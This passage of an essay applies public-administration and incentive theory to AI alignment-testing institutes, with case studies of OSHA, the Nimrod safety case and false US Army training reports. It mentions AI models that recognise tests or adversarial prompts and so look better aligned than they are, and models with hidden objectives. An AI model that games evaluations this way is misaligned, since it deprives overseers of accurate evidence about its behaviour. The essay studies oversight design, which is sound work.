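Security agencies have had trouble before with numbers that are easy to collect. Roberts points out that the United States may have few terrorists to prosecute, in which case the FBI can't judge its success by the number of convictions. Congress's auditors also found that federal prosecutors had exaggerated their terrorism convictions for 2002 by wrongly labelling three in four cases as "international terrorism". A testing institute that reported how many misaligned models it had caught would have a similar difficulty, since a low count could mean good models or bad tests.

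### Attempts to measure the types

Wilson assigned agencies to types by judgement. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, tried to do so by counting observable objectives. They coded over 20,000 objectives from US federal agencies' performance reports from 2000 to 2012. An objective counted as observable if people could attribute its attainment directly to the agency's own programmes, and as unobservable if its attainment depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions outside the agency's control. This rule separates production and craft agencies from procedural and coping ones, but it can't by itself separate procedural from coping agencies, because that depends on whether managers can see the work.

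Resh and Cho used the coding to test Wilson's claim that career officials are better at running production and craft agencies, while political appointees are better at running procedural and coping agencies. One plausible reason is that when people can't settle an argument by looking at results, someone has to make a political choice.

The evidence supports half of the claim fairly well. Politicisation, in which a president puts more of his own people into management posts, was associated with worse performance in craft and production agencies. There was less support for the idea that procedural and coping agencies particularly need appointees. If they do, leaving appointees' posts empty should hurt those agencies most, but vacancies were associated with lower performance only in agencies that didn't fit any of Wilson's types.

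Other research gives reasons to be careful with both results. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2023) found that, during the Trump administration, agencies where a post had been empty for three or four years rated their own performance about one standard deviation lower than agencies with confirmed leaders. The two studies cover different years, and an average over all agencies could hide differences between types, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Presidents also choose which agencies to politicise. Hollibaugh (2014) examined 1,307 of Barack Obama's first appointees and found that those chosen for political reasons more often went where their contribution to an agency's work would be less noticeable. An agency that performs badly after such appointments may therefore have been doing badly already.

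Any such test also needs a measure of performance. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies* (2025) notes that there is no measure like profit for comparing federal agencies. Researchers often ask officials how well their agency is doing, but officials are least able to know this when their agency's outcomes can't be observed. So the evidence is probably weakest for agencies that resemble an alignment tester.

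Resh and Cho's study is a working paper, last revised in April 2020. Resh's CV (2024) lists a book version under contract with Cambridge University Press. Even if the findings hold up, they concern who should lead an agency, not whether staff whose outcomes can't be observed shift their effort to paperwork.

Hollandsworth's (2021) Virginia Tech dissertation, *Institutionalizing Performance Management*, comes a little closer to that question. He used a 2017 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The survey covered about 2,750 federal managers in 24 agencies, and Hollandsworth compared how far managers in each of Wilson's types said they had adopted various performance measures.

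These results fit Wilson's grid well. Compared with production agencies, the odds that a manager reported extensive use of outcome measures were 19% lower in procedural agencies and 39% lower in coping agencies. For output measures, the odds were 37% lower in craft agencies and 47% lower in coping agencies, with no clear difference between procedural and production agencies.

The test is partly circular. Hollandsworth sorted the agencies into types by what managers said about their use of output and outcome measures, so the sorting itself would produce some of this pattern. His least circular result concerns whether managers used performance information when making decisions. Agency type explained less than half of one percent of the variation in that use, and craft agencies scored higher than production agencies, which Wilson's scheme doesn't predict.

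The type also explained only about 1% of the variation in adopting performance measures. But the data are individual managers' answers, and an agency's type can't explain why managers in the same agency answer differently. A fair reading is that type makes some difference but many other things matter more. Hollandsworth's strongest predictors were a culture in which managers have authority and answer for results, and the capacity to evaluate performance.

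### Attribution and detection

Under Resh and Cho's rule, the hypothetical objective "Evaluate each new model within 30 days" clearly counts as observable, because an institute with enough staff and access to the models can achieve it by itself. A second hypothetical objective, "No deployed model acts against its user's instructions", clearly counts as unobservable, because it also depends on developers, users and attackers.

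The answer for the 30-day objective is a little too generous. Evaluating a model is an output in Wilson's sense, and even a worthless evaluation would meet the objective if it were delivered within 30 days. An institute that filled its annual report with such objectives would look like an agency with observable outcomes.

The rule measures attribution, which is whether people can credit or blame an agency for a result. *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (Krause, 2025) makes the related point that an agency can seem to perform poorly because of events it doesn't control. Alignment adds a problem of detection, which is whether anyone knows what the result was. With road deaths, detection is good because the police record nearly all of them, but attribution is hard because nobody can easily say how many deaths a safety campaign prevented.

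The opposite case could arise if an intelligence service trained its own model, ran it on an isolated network and set the objective that the model never leave an important cable out of a summary. Resh and Cho's rule would code this objective as observable because no outsider is involved. Yet the service could fail to meet it every week for years without noticing.

The two problems also need different remedies. To help with attribution, a government could introduce a safety programme in some ministries a year earlier than in others and compare their incidents. The comparison would be useless if neither group noticed its incidents.

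Poor detection also distorts trends. If models cause 50 harmful incidents a year in a ministry and staff notice one in ten, the annual report lists five. If staff then learn to notice one in five, the next report lists ten, although there were still 50 incidents. An outsider who reads only the reports can't tell this from a real doubling, so an agency that gets better at finding failures may have to explain why it reports more of them.

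### Objections to the typology

Real agencies mix types, so labels for whole departments can be misleading. Hollandsworth's method classifies the Treasury as a coping agency, though it contains the tax service, one of Wilson's standard examples of a production agency. The method also classifies the Defense Department as coping, while Wilson thought of peacetime forces as procedural. It classifies the Commerce Department as a production agency, but that label reveals almost nothing about the people who test models at CAISI, an institute within the department. Roberts describes a similar mixture at the CIA, where many administrative and analytical tasks kept the agency from developing a coherent perspective of its own.

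Classifying tasks instead of departments answers the objection but weakens the theory somewhat, because Wilson's claims about leadership apply to whole agencies, and one director has to manage all the tasks. A director who is good at making engineers follow test procedures may be bad at managing investigators, who need room to follow a lead.

Treating observability as a yes-or-no question also discards information. A strong alignment test and a weak one both leave the outcome partly hidden, so the grid puts them in the same category. Wilson's defenders can answer this objection by restating his claim as a tendency: the less managers can see of results, the more they manage by procedure. Researchers could test that version with a graded measure like Resh and Cho's, though they might find that the tendency is weak.

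The strongest practical objection is that governments can spend money to make outcomes observable. Hollandsworth's findings lend it some support, because managers who reported more capacity to evaluate performance also reported more performance measures. But the same managers answered both sets of questions, and having a measure is different from seeing an outcome. His method classes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a production agency, even though its most important outcome is the absence of accidents so rare that a decade without one proves little.

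Sometimes a change in structure is enough. Zegart retells an example by Bendor and Hammond in which nine intelligence officers each track one of three kinds of group in one of three regions, and five of them report that terrorist activity is rising. A bureau chief warns the director only if at least two of the bureau's three officers report a rise, and the director warns the president only if at least two of the three chiefs give a warning. If each bureau covers one region, most of the five reports go to the same bureau, so only one chief warns the director and the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers one kind of group, the same reports lead two chiefs to warn the director, and the president gets a warning. An office that collects reports of AI incidents could likewise miss a dangerous model if it sorted them by ministry, when sorting them by model would have revealed the pattern.

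An agency can also pay to observe some outcomes. If an intelligence service paid an analyst to read all the original cables behind one in every 20 summaries, it would learn roughly how often the model leaves out something important. It would also lose about 5% of the labour the model was supposed to save. The objection is therefore largely right for ordinary use of a model, and a ministry that calls such outcomes unobservable may only mean that it hasn't paid to observe them.

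The reply has to rest on conditions that nobody can sample yet, such as a war in which an enemy feeds the model false cables and its users are too rushed to check anything. Checking summaries in peacetime doesn't show what the model would do under those conditions.

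## How hidden results push agencies toward paperwork

An institute that can't find out how an approved model would behave in a war still has to report to its minister every year, and the minister has to answer questions in the legislature. Few ministers could answer "We can't tell whether these systems are aligned" year after year, even though it may be honest. In the United States, the Government Performance and Results Act has required agencies since 1993 to assess themselves "in an objective, quantifiable, and measurable form", according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*. An institute can easily report in that form how many models it tested, but it can't count the hidden faults it missed.

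In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson writes that business managers watch the bottom line (profit), while agency managers watch the "top line", the constraints that outsiders place on them. He adds that legislators impose most of these rules and that many officials dislike them as much as the public does. According to Law & Liberty, such procedural demands are probably the most significant of Wilson's reasons why agencies fail at critical tasks.

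Rules alone don't explain the problem, though, because Wilson found far more of them at McDonald's than at the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles. The McDonald's operations manual was six hundred pages long and prescribed the order for flipping rows of hamburgers. But a McDonald's manager sees the queue and the takings every day, so if a rule drives customers away, somebody will probably notice. An institute looking for hidden faults gets no such signal, so a useless rule can stay in its manual as long as a useful one.

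Staff soon learn which mistakes their superiors can prove. Wilson jokes that bureau chiefs in the State Department would end up on welfare if their pay depended on showing that they had met their objectives. An auditor can establish within minutes that a signature is missing. In an example with invented numbers, a tester has one free day, and can either finish a risk assessment or look for faults that the standard tests don't cover. If she leaves the assessment unfinished, there is a 50% chance that an auditor will reprimand her. There is a 1% chance that a hidden fault will cause an incident while she holds the post, and a day's search would halve that chance. Even if the incident would damage her career 20 times as much as the reprimand, finishing the assessment reduces the expected harm to her career five times as much as searching does. The people whom an incident would harm might well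 want her to search.

If many testers make the same choice, paperwork gradually replaces searching without anyone deciding it should. Wilson compared this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, because work with measurable results tends to drive out work whose results nobody can measure. Managers then promote people with complete files, and new recruits learn the job from the forms. Eventually staff may see completing the file as the purpose of the job.

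A visible failure doesn't necessarily reverse the push toward paperwork. Behn's *The Big Questions of Public Management* describes a "micromanagement cycle" in which procedural rules prevent agencies from producing results, and the poor results lead to more procedural rules. *Managing for Motivation* (2022) likewise finds that the usual response to failed monitoring is more monitoring. It is hard to disprove that the last attempt failed only because it was too weak. When the outcome is hidden, a successful attempt would also be hard to recognise.

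None of this has to happen. A legislature can accept an honest statement of uncertainty, a manager can protect time for searching, and some testers will search even if it hurts their careers.

### Workplace inspectors and visible hazards

This crowding out can happen even when people work hard, as Wilson's example of workplace inspectors shows. An OSHA inspector who finds a missing guardrail can photograph it, look up the rule and write a citation within minutes. If the hazard is solvent vapour, the inspector may have to sample the air for a whole shift, send the samples to a laboratory and argue with the employer about what dose is safe. In davekasten's retelling of Wilson, inspectors concentrated on clear-cut safety violations with minor consequences and neglected health hazards that mattered more but were harder to measure.

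According to a 1979 article on OSHA reform in the magazine *Regulation*, inspectors had strong reasons to cite long lists of violations as proof that they were doing a "good job". They also made over half their visits to small firms, which accounted for less than a fifth of serious injuries. Small sites may be quicker to inspect, which would help inspectors if they were judged by the number of visits.

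Even the visible violations were an imperfect guide to danger. *Decentralizing Occupational Health and Safety Regulation* (McCaffrey, 1984) reports the argument that most accidents come from brief lapses in safe practice, which an inspector would see only by being there all the time. An inspector who arrives in the afternoon can cite a missing guardrail but cannot see that a worker reached into a moving machine that morning.

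Even the critics of OSHA whose case McCaffrey summarises conceded that it had reduced some major health hazards, including asbestos, cotton dust and lead, the kind of hazards that inspectors supposedly neglected. Morantz compared federal and state enforcement in the construction industry and found that federal inspectors typically cited more violations and that federal enforcement lowered the estimated frequency of nonfatal injuries. Citing visible violations can therefore do some good, at least where the violations cause injuries, but it leaves in place the hazards that nobody looks for. An AI-testing institute would be in a similar position if it became very good at measuring whether models help people write malware and stopped looking for hidden objectives.

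### The economics of rewarding documents

Economists have worked out how much a manager should reward performance that is hard to measure. In the simplest case, a tester has one task, and her manager pays her a fixed salary plus a share b of her measured performance. The measure equals her effort, t, plus random error with variance s. The burden of her effort, measured in money, is ct²/2, which rises faster when c is larger. She adds effort until the burden of one more unit equals the extra pay it brings, which happens at t = b/c.

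A bigger share therefore produces more effort, but it also makes her income depend more on luck. To accept that risk she needs extra pay of rb²s/2, where r is her aversion to risk. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the agency, the share that leaves the tester and the agency best off together is:

b = 1/(1 + rcs)

With r = 2 and c = 1, the best share is 0.5 when s is 0.5. When s rises to 50, the best share falls to about 0.01, and the tester puts in about a fiftieth as much extra effort. At that level of noise, a bonus would mostly reward luck, so the manager might as well pay a flat salary.

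Completed risk assessments are much easier to measure than the discovery of hidden faults. If s is 0.01 for them, the formula gives a share of 0.98. A legislator who applied the formula separately to each task would reward paperwork almost fully and the discovery of hidden faults hardly at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this would be a mistake when one person does both tasks. In their teaching example, tests can measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores gives teachers a reason to neglect everything else. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

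Suppose that every extra hour a tester spends on documents takes half an hour from searching for faults and half an hour from her free time. If an hour of searching is worth twice as much as an hour of paperwork, the agency loses as much from the missing half-hour as it gains from the extra documents. The best reward for documents is then zero, even if the manager can measure them perfectly. If searching is worth three times as much, the manager should penalise paperwork. If the two are equally valuable, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a share of only about 0.29 for documents, compared with 0.5 in the one-task case with the same r, c and s.

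In their most extreme case, the worker doesn't care how she divides her time between tasks. She likes the job enough to put in a normal day without a bonus, and will split the day as her manager asks. Even a small bonus for one task draws all her effort to that task, so the best contract is a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for this in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They argue that a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owned.

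When a manager can't reward the main task, the next best option is to remove distractions from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore call rigid bureaucratic rules an optimal response to poor measurement. The rules in their model forbid competing activities, such as personal business during working hours. A ban on testers doing paid consultancy for AI developers would fit that description, but a rule requiring another form would not, because filling it in would be a competing activity.

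They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and those that are hard to measure to another. A testing institute could let a clerk keep the inventory of models while an engineer looks for faults. This helps to a point, but only the engineer can document what she tried.

#### Several masters and few bonuses

Agencies usually have several masters. In *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector*, Dixit (2002) reviews incentive theory and case studies of public bodies, and like Wilson he stresses that they have many tasks. If n masters set their rewards separately, the one-task formula becomes 1/(1 + nrcs), because each master counts only its own benefit from the extra effort but has to compensate the worker for all the extra risk. Divided oversight therefore weakens rewards for uncertain results much more than rewards for paperwork. With four masters, the total share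 for the noisy task falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the share for documents falls only from 0.98 to 0.93.

Civil servants seldom receive large bonuses, but the formula can still apply to them because b can stand for anything that depends on the measured work, including a promotion or the avoidance of a reprimand. The political scientist Charles Cameron and his co-authors note that civil-service law limits dismissals and changes in salary, and that public-sector unions oppose performance contracts. Civil-service protection probably makes the pressure toward paperwork weaker than it would be in a firm that treated its staff in the same way.

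The evidence for the formula is also mixed. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, argued that the data don't show incentives becoming weaker as risk increases, and sometimes show the opposite. His explanation is that an employer in an uncertain business often doesn't know what to tell workers to do, so it lets them decide and pays them by results. That works for a sales force in a new market because the employer can count the sales, but it doesn't help an agency that can't see its results.

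The formula also assumes that the measure is noisy but correct on average. This assumption fails for alignment, because the record of a model that recognises tests may consistently make it look better aligned than it is.

Frey, Homberg and Osterloh (2013), in *Organizational Control Systems and Pay-for-Performance in the Public Service*, question whether this kind of theory suits public servants at all. They accept that it can work in firms. When Safelite Auto Glass started paying by the piece, productivity rose 36% and salary costs rose only 9%. But it is much harder to pay a police force by results. Dutch police forces had contracts that rewarded them for meeting targets, such as numbers of fines and suspects brought to prosecution. Frey and colleagues doubt that these contracts did much to reduce crime.

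They also cite many experiments in which rewards weakened people's own motivation to do a task, an effect called crowding out. This harms performance only when people already cared about the task, they see the reward as an attempt to control them, and the reward is too weak to make up for the lost motivation. All three conditions could easily hold for a tester who joined an institute because she worried about AI. A reward for documents would then take some of her time away from searching and possibly weaken her interest in it, though the model includes only the lost time.

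### Ritual, ceremony and audit

Sociologists and management scholars explain much of the same paperwork without mentioning rewards. In his 1979 article *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, William Ouchi asked whether managers can measure the result of work and whether they understand how the work produces it. Managers of a tin-can factory know the necessary steps, so they can watch workers carry them out. The owner of a boutique may not know what makes a good salesperson, but she can count the sales. Managers of a research laboratory can neither measure a discovery in good time nor say which steps lead to one.

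Ouchi expected the laboratory to control its staff through "ritual and ceremony", which he also called clan control. He meant recruiting people carefully, training them for years and using ceremonies to show newcomers what the group admires, not filling in pointless forms. A laboratory does this when it hires only people with doctorates and gives prizes for good work.

Wilson asks whether managers can see the work, whereas Ouchi's second question is whether they know which work produces the result. A fixed alignment test is a procedural task in Wilson's terms because managers can watch staff carry it out. But nobody knows which tests would reveal a hidden objective, so on Ouchi's account watching the staff isn't enough, and the agency should choose and train its testers as a laboratory does. Frey and colleagues, who build on Ouchi, likewise recommend selection and socialisation for public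 services whose results are hard to measure. However, a legislator can inspect a procedure more easily than a tester's professional values.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) that organisations often adopt a procedure because society regards it as proper, whether or not it helps them work. A school needs certified teachers and recognised subjects to count as a school. Close inspection might show that what happens in classrooms doesn't match the official picture, so schools tend to inspect teaching only lightly. Sociologists call this gap between formal procedures and real work decoupling. It can be useful because it lets teachers get on with teaching while the school remains respectable.

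Michael Power, a professor of accounting, was more worried about this. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how, when auditors can't easily check the quality of work, they check the organisation's system for controlling quality instead. A hospital, for instance, may have to show that it has a complaints procedure and minutes from its safety committee. Sometimes staff keep these checks separate from their real work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. But Power also described colonisation, in which the need to be auditable changes the work itself.

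In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which staff carry out the policy faithfully but it has little connection with the goal. They thought the second gap had become more common as outside pressure made organisations implement their policies, especially where the effects are hard to measure.

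Applying all these theories to a single rule makes their differences clearer. Suppose a testing institute's rules require 50 adversarial prompts for each model, and the models have learned to recognise such prompts.

- On Meyer and Rowan's account, the engineer records 50 prompts in the file and tests the model in her own way, perhaps quite well.
- On Power's account, she may give up the long, exploratory conversations she used to have with models, because they don't fit the form.
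- On Bromley and Powell's account, she runs all 50 prompts every time, exactly as the rule requires, and learns almost nothing.

In the first case, an auditor could catch the mismatch by comparing the file with the engineer's work. In the third, the engineer did what the file says, so the auditor would find perfect compliance. The third case is more worrying for alignment because this comparison is the usual remedy for false paperwork.

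The theories also disagree about who could change this. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a manager can choose better rewards and redesign jobs. If they are right, removing the reward for documents should bring back some searching. Meyer and Rowan would expect the documents to survive, because outsiders would still demand them. Wilson was more sceptical still. According to John DiIulio in The Regulatory Review, Wilson insisted in an earlier book on the FBI and the federal drug agency that leaders and reformers can't simply choose or revise what agencies do. An institute could partly settle this by dropping its document targets and recording how its testers spent the next year.

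### Three predictions

These theories suggest three different ways in which a security agency might respond to responsibility for alignment.

| Prediction | What people would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual compliance | The agency goes on running and filing tests after learning that they no longer reveal anything | It drops or replaces such tests, or its testers still find planted faults |
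| Shift to measurable substitutes | Staff and money move from hidden objectives to dangers that tests can measure | Work on hidden objectives keeps its share of the budget while producing little to report |
| Refusal of the task | The agency narrows its remit, or leaves alignment to another body or to developers | It asks for the job, along with the staff and powers to do it |

**Ritual compliance** means carrying out and documenting a procedure that neither improves the outcome nor gives information about it. A seeded-fault test, in which somebody plants faults in models for testers to find, is better evidence of ritual than a thick file or a bored tester. If the testers find 16 of 20 planted faults, their procedure gives information. If they find none and the agency carries on as before, the procedure is probably a ritual. The planted faults have to resemble those that people worry about,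 since finding easy faults doesn't show that testers can find harder ones.

Another sign is whether test results ever change a decision. An institute might approve 40 models in a row because all 40 were good, but if nobody there can describe a result that would have led to a refusal, the test has little effect on its decisions. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows that safety documents can look like evidence to the people relying on them.

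The OSHA inspectors are an example of substitution, because their citations described real hazards. An AI-testing institute that moved from work on hidden objectives to work on malware would also be doing something useful, which makes the change harder to criticise. The change might even be right, because if foreign intelligence services were using models to break into power stations, a sensible director would move people to that problem whether or not it was easier to measure. To tell such a decision from substitution, an outsider would need to know the director's reasons, and preferably see a written estimate of the risks from before the move.

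Wilson's best cases of refusal involve agencies that already had another task. According to davekasten, the FBI didn't want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could solve a kidnapping but nobody could "solve" drug trafficking. But in 1982 the attorney general gave the bureau authority over drug crimes alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration. A defence ministry might similarly prefer to leave alignment to a civilian institute, and a president or prime minister might overrule the ministry.

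Declining to certify a particular model is different from refusing the task. The outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment was doing its job. An agency that reports "we tested this model and can't reach a conclusion" tells its government much more than one that never tests for alignment or removes the word from its remit.

Because the theory predicts three possible responses, almost anything an agency does could seem to confirm it, so the theory is more useful if it also predicts when each response will occur. Ritual compliance is most likely where a law explicitly requires evidence about alignment, because the agency then has to produce something on that subject. Substitution is more likely under a broad mandate such as "AI security", which the agency can partly fulfill with measurable work. Refusal should be most common in old agencies with a settled task and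 enough political support to decline a new one. A new institute created to test AI can hardly refuse, although it can decide that some parts of the job are someone else's responsibility.

If ritual compliance were just as common in agencies under no pressure to report, the causal chain would be wrong or at least incomplete. Laziness, poor training or a lack of money could also produce empty tests. Comparing agencies with similar budgets but different reporting duties would help separate these explanations, but with so few AI-testing institutes, the comparison would be weak for years.

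### Procedure as protection

Many procedures do more than protect agencies from blame. Some exist because governments once paid officials by results. As Wilson recounts in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, a French colonel in the seventeenth century could take the king's money to run his regiment and keep whatever he didn't spend. Some American prison wardens received a fixed sum per prisoner on similar terms, which gave them a reason to starve the prisoners. Salaries and spending rules removed those temptations, along with a reason to be thrifty.

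Procedures also settle disputes about what an agency should achieve. Wilson imagines a welfare department that pays every claimant within 24 hours. This pleases one senator but angers another, because paying so quickly almost certainly means paying people who don't qualify. The department can't determine by measurement how to balance speed and accuracy, so somebody with political authority has to decide. A rule then requires the clerks to apply that decision to everyone.

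Both arguments apply to AI. If an institute refuses a company's model, the company may reasonably ask whether its rivals faced the same tests, and a court can answer only if the institute kept records. If the institute had no fixed procedure, a minister could also quietly press it to approve a favoured firm's model. Intelligence agencies arguably need such records even more, because few outsiders can watch them work. Giving testers complete freedom to follow their instincts would make these abuses easier.

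A file can therefore be useless as evidence of alignment and still protect people from arbitrary treatment. If a reformer abolished it because it revealed no hidden objectives, the company would also lose its grounds for appeal. But a fair procedure doesn't make a weak test more informative. If the institute gives every developer's model the same 50 prompts and the models recognise all of them as tests, it has treated the developers equally but learned nothing about whether their models are aligned.

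An official can check a tester's declaration that she owns no shares in the developer, and a rival company has good reason to want that declaration. But nobody can yet check a signed statement that a model has no hidden objectives, and keeping it in the same file as the declaration may make it look more trustworthy than it is.

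## Security agencies whose paperwork stopped tracking safety

Britain's Ministry of Defence kept a safety file on the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. Engineers had assessed some of the hazards it listed, but nobody had properly assessed the others, and officials signed the whole file as evidence that the aircraft was safe. The US Army, the American nuclear missile force and the offices that approve government computer systems have also relied on records that were weak evidence of safety or readiness. The agencies' inability to observe results explains some of these failures well, but tight budgets, overwork and a contractor's conduct explain much of the rest.

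### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air before a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. As Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts, the crew got a fire warning eleven minutes later, smoke entered the cabin, and they turned towards Kandahar. A Harrier pilot flying above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

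The defence secretary appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to look into the wider causes. Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried hot air through the same bay. Engineers had created this hazard in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it to a cooling system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The fleet had therefore carried the hazard for years before XV230 caught fire.

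A safety case is supposed to find such hazards, and British military regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002. The people who write it list what could go wrong, judge how bad and how likely each hazard is, and close a hazard only when they have dealt with it or can justify accepting it. Anyone can see that the document has been signed, but not whether the work behind it prevented a rare catastrophe.

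Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left much of its share unfinished. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which records that 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230, H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance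 in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ signed without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the project team hadn't read them carefully.

The project team then had to classify the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". This changed the hazard's status from unfinished to acceptable without making the aircraft any safer. According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that an explosion in that bay had been graded "improbable". He said the grade should have been higher, and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

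In his speech, Haddon-Cave said the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely. His Review puts more of the blame on the ministry, because its own team carried out the last phase and misclassified the hazard that killed the crew.

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In November 2004, four months before the team finished it, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". But most of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway, so the safety case came to document what they already believed.

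Auditors were unlikely to correct them, because audits of military safety cases tended to cover the process of writing the cases rather than their substance. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already made the same complaint about railway audits, saying they "tended to chase paper trails".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, since he knew which of the open hazards had killed people. Even so, the defects were unusually easy to find, because anyone could have learned from BAE Systems' reports, without inspecting an aircraft, that many hazards were still open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own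 procedures, and apologised.

#### Savings targets and reorganisation

The project team had plenty of other work. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's thirteenth chapter, describes years of savings and reorganisation. The ministry's logistics organisation, which looked after aircraft in service, had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demand for flights. The ministry also abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and stopped doing full airworthiness audits. In 1998 a review team had warned that the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod fleet's safety. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

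Cuts on this scale might have harmed safety even if everyone could have seen the fire risk. But they also fit the economic theory of rewards for measurable work, because a manager could prove that he had saved money but not that he had prevented a fire. A former senior officer told the Review that RAF officers once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets to get ahead.

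In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who operate the aircraft. Named individuals, called duty holders, now answer for risks to life and own the safety cases. The ministry's safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, offers no template because people could fill one in with "minimal critical analysis". Haddon-Cave had asked the ministry to call the documents "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety, but the manual keeps the term "safety case".

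A chapter on the oil and gas industry from the MIT Energy Initiative uses the Nimrod as its example of a "Paperwork Culture", and presents the Review as blaming the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself was milder, telling the nuclear engineers that safety cases are invaluable when used properly, but that people can also use them as a comfort blanket.

Only a little evidence shows whether the reforms worked. In 2016 a routine inspection found major electrical problems in the RAF's six Sentry radar aircraft, and the RAF effectively grounded the fleet before any of them caught fire. Aerossurance, an air safety consultancy, still doubted the progress made since 2006, partly because the Sentry had a type of insulation that had burned in a fatal airliner fire in 1998.

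### The Army's impossible training calendar

A careful reader could have caught the Nimrod's open hazards, but a false training certificate is much harder for a headquarters to detect because it looks the same as a true one. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study published by the US Army War College, found that army officers routinely certified work that nobody had done.

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers who teach and do research at the War College, started with how much the army required. A 2002 study by the college had found that the mandatory training for a company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers, added up to 297 days a year. Company commanders had 256 training days available, so even a perfectly organised commander could complete at most 86% of it. In 2012 the army's inspector general visited 16 sites where companies were preparing for deployment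 and found none where the companies could complete all the required training and administration.

Reports to headquarters nevertheless showed compliance close to 100%. A general with a calendar could have worked out that some of them were false.

To find out how officers managed this, Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of them. They spoke to captains at two bases in Georgia and Virginia, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon and former commanders of battalions and brigades. Many began by denying that they had ever given a false report. After about 20 minutes, phrases such as "checking the box" usually came up, and then the examples:

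- In a nine-man squad, the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate.
- A platoon sergeant simply printed certificates with his soldiers' names on them.
- Officers in a war zone had to provide quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. They called the platoons to the radio, told them not to touch girls, and reported the training as done.
- For months a captain's unit reported 90% of its vehicles as ready, though he expected all of them to break down if anyone ordered them to move.
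- Officers invented dates for counselling sessions that had never taken place, taking care to avoid weekends.

The people who received these reports mostly knew they were unreliable. "Nobody believes the data," one Pentagon staff officer said. A colonel described a brigade commander whose weekly report was due on Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, and the companies ended up describing events that hadn't happened yet.

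Wong and Gerras attribute the officers' lack of guilt to "ethical fading", a psychological term for losing sight of the moral side of a decision. An officer may hesitate over the first false signature, but after hundreds, signing is just a way to get past the bureaucracy. Ticking a false box on a screen is also easier than telling a superior the same lie face to face.

The study has no random sample, so it can't show what share of reports were false, and conversations with scores of officers can't prove its claim that officers in general routinely lie. But those officers had little reason to confess to things they hadn't done, and the evidence from the calendar doesn't depend on their honesty.

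Training is meant to produce soldiers who do well in a war, which is Wilson's example of an outcome hidden in peacetime. A skipped course may have no visible consequence for years, so officers could skip it safely. But overload was the more basic cause, because 297 days of required courses wouldn't have fitted into 256 available days even if generals could have measured exactly how much each course helped.

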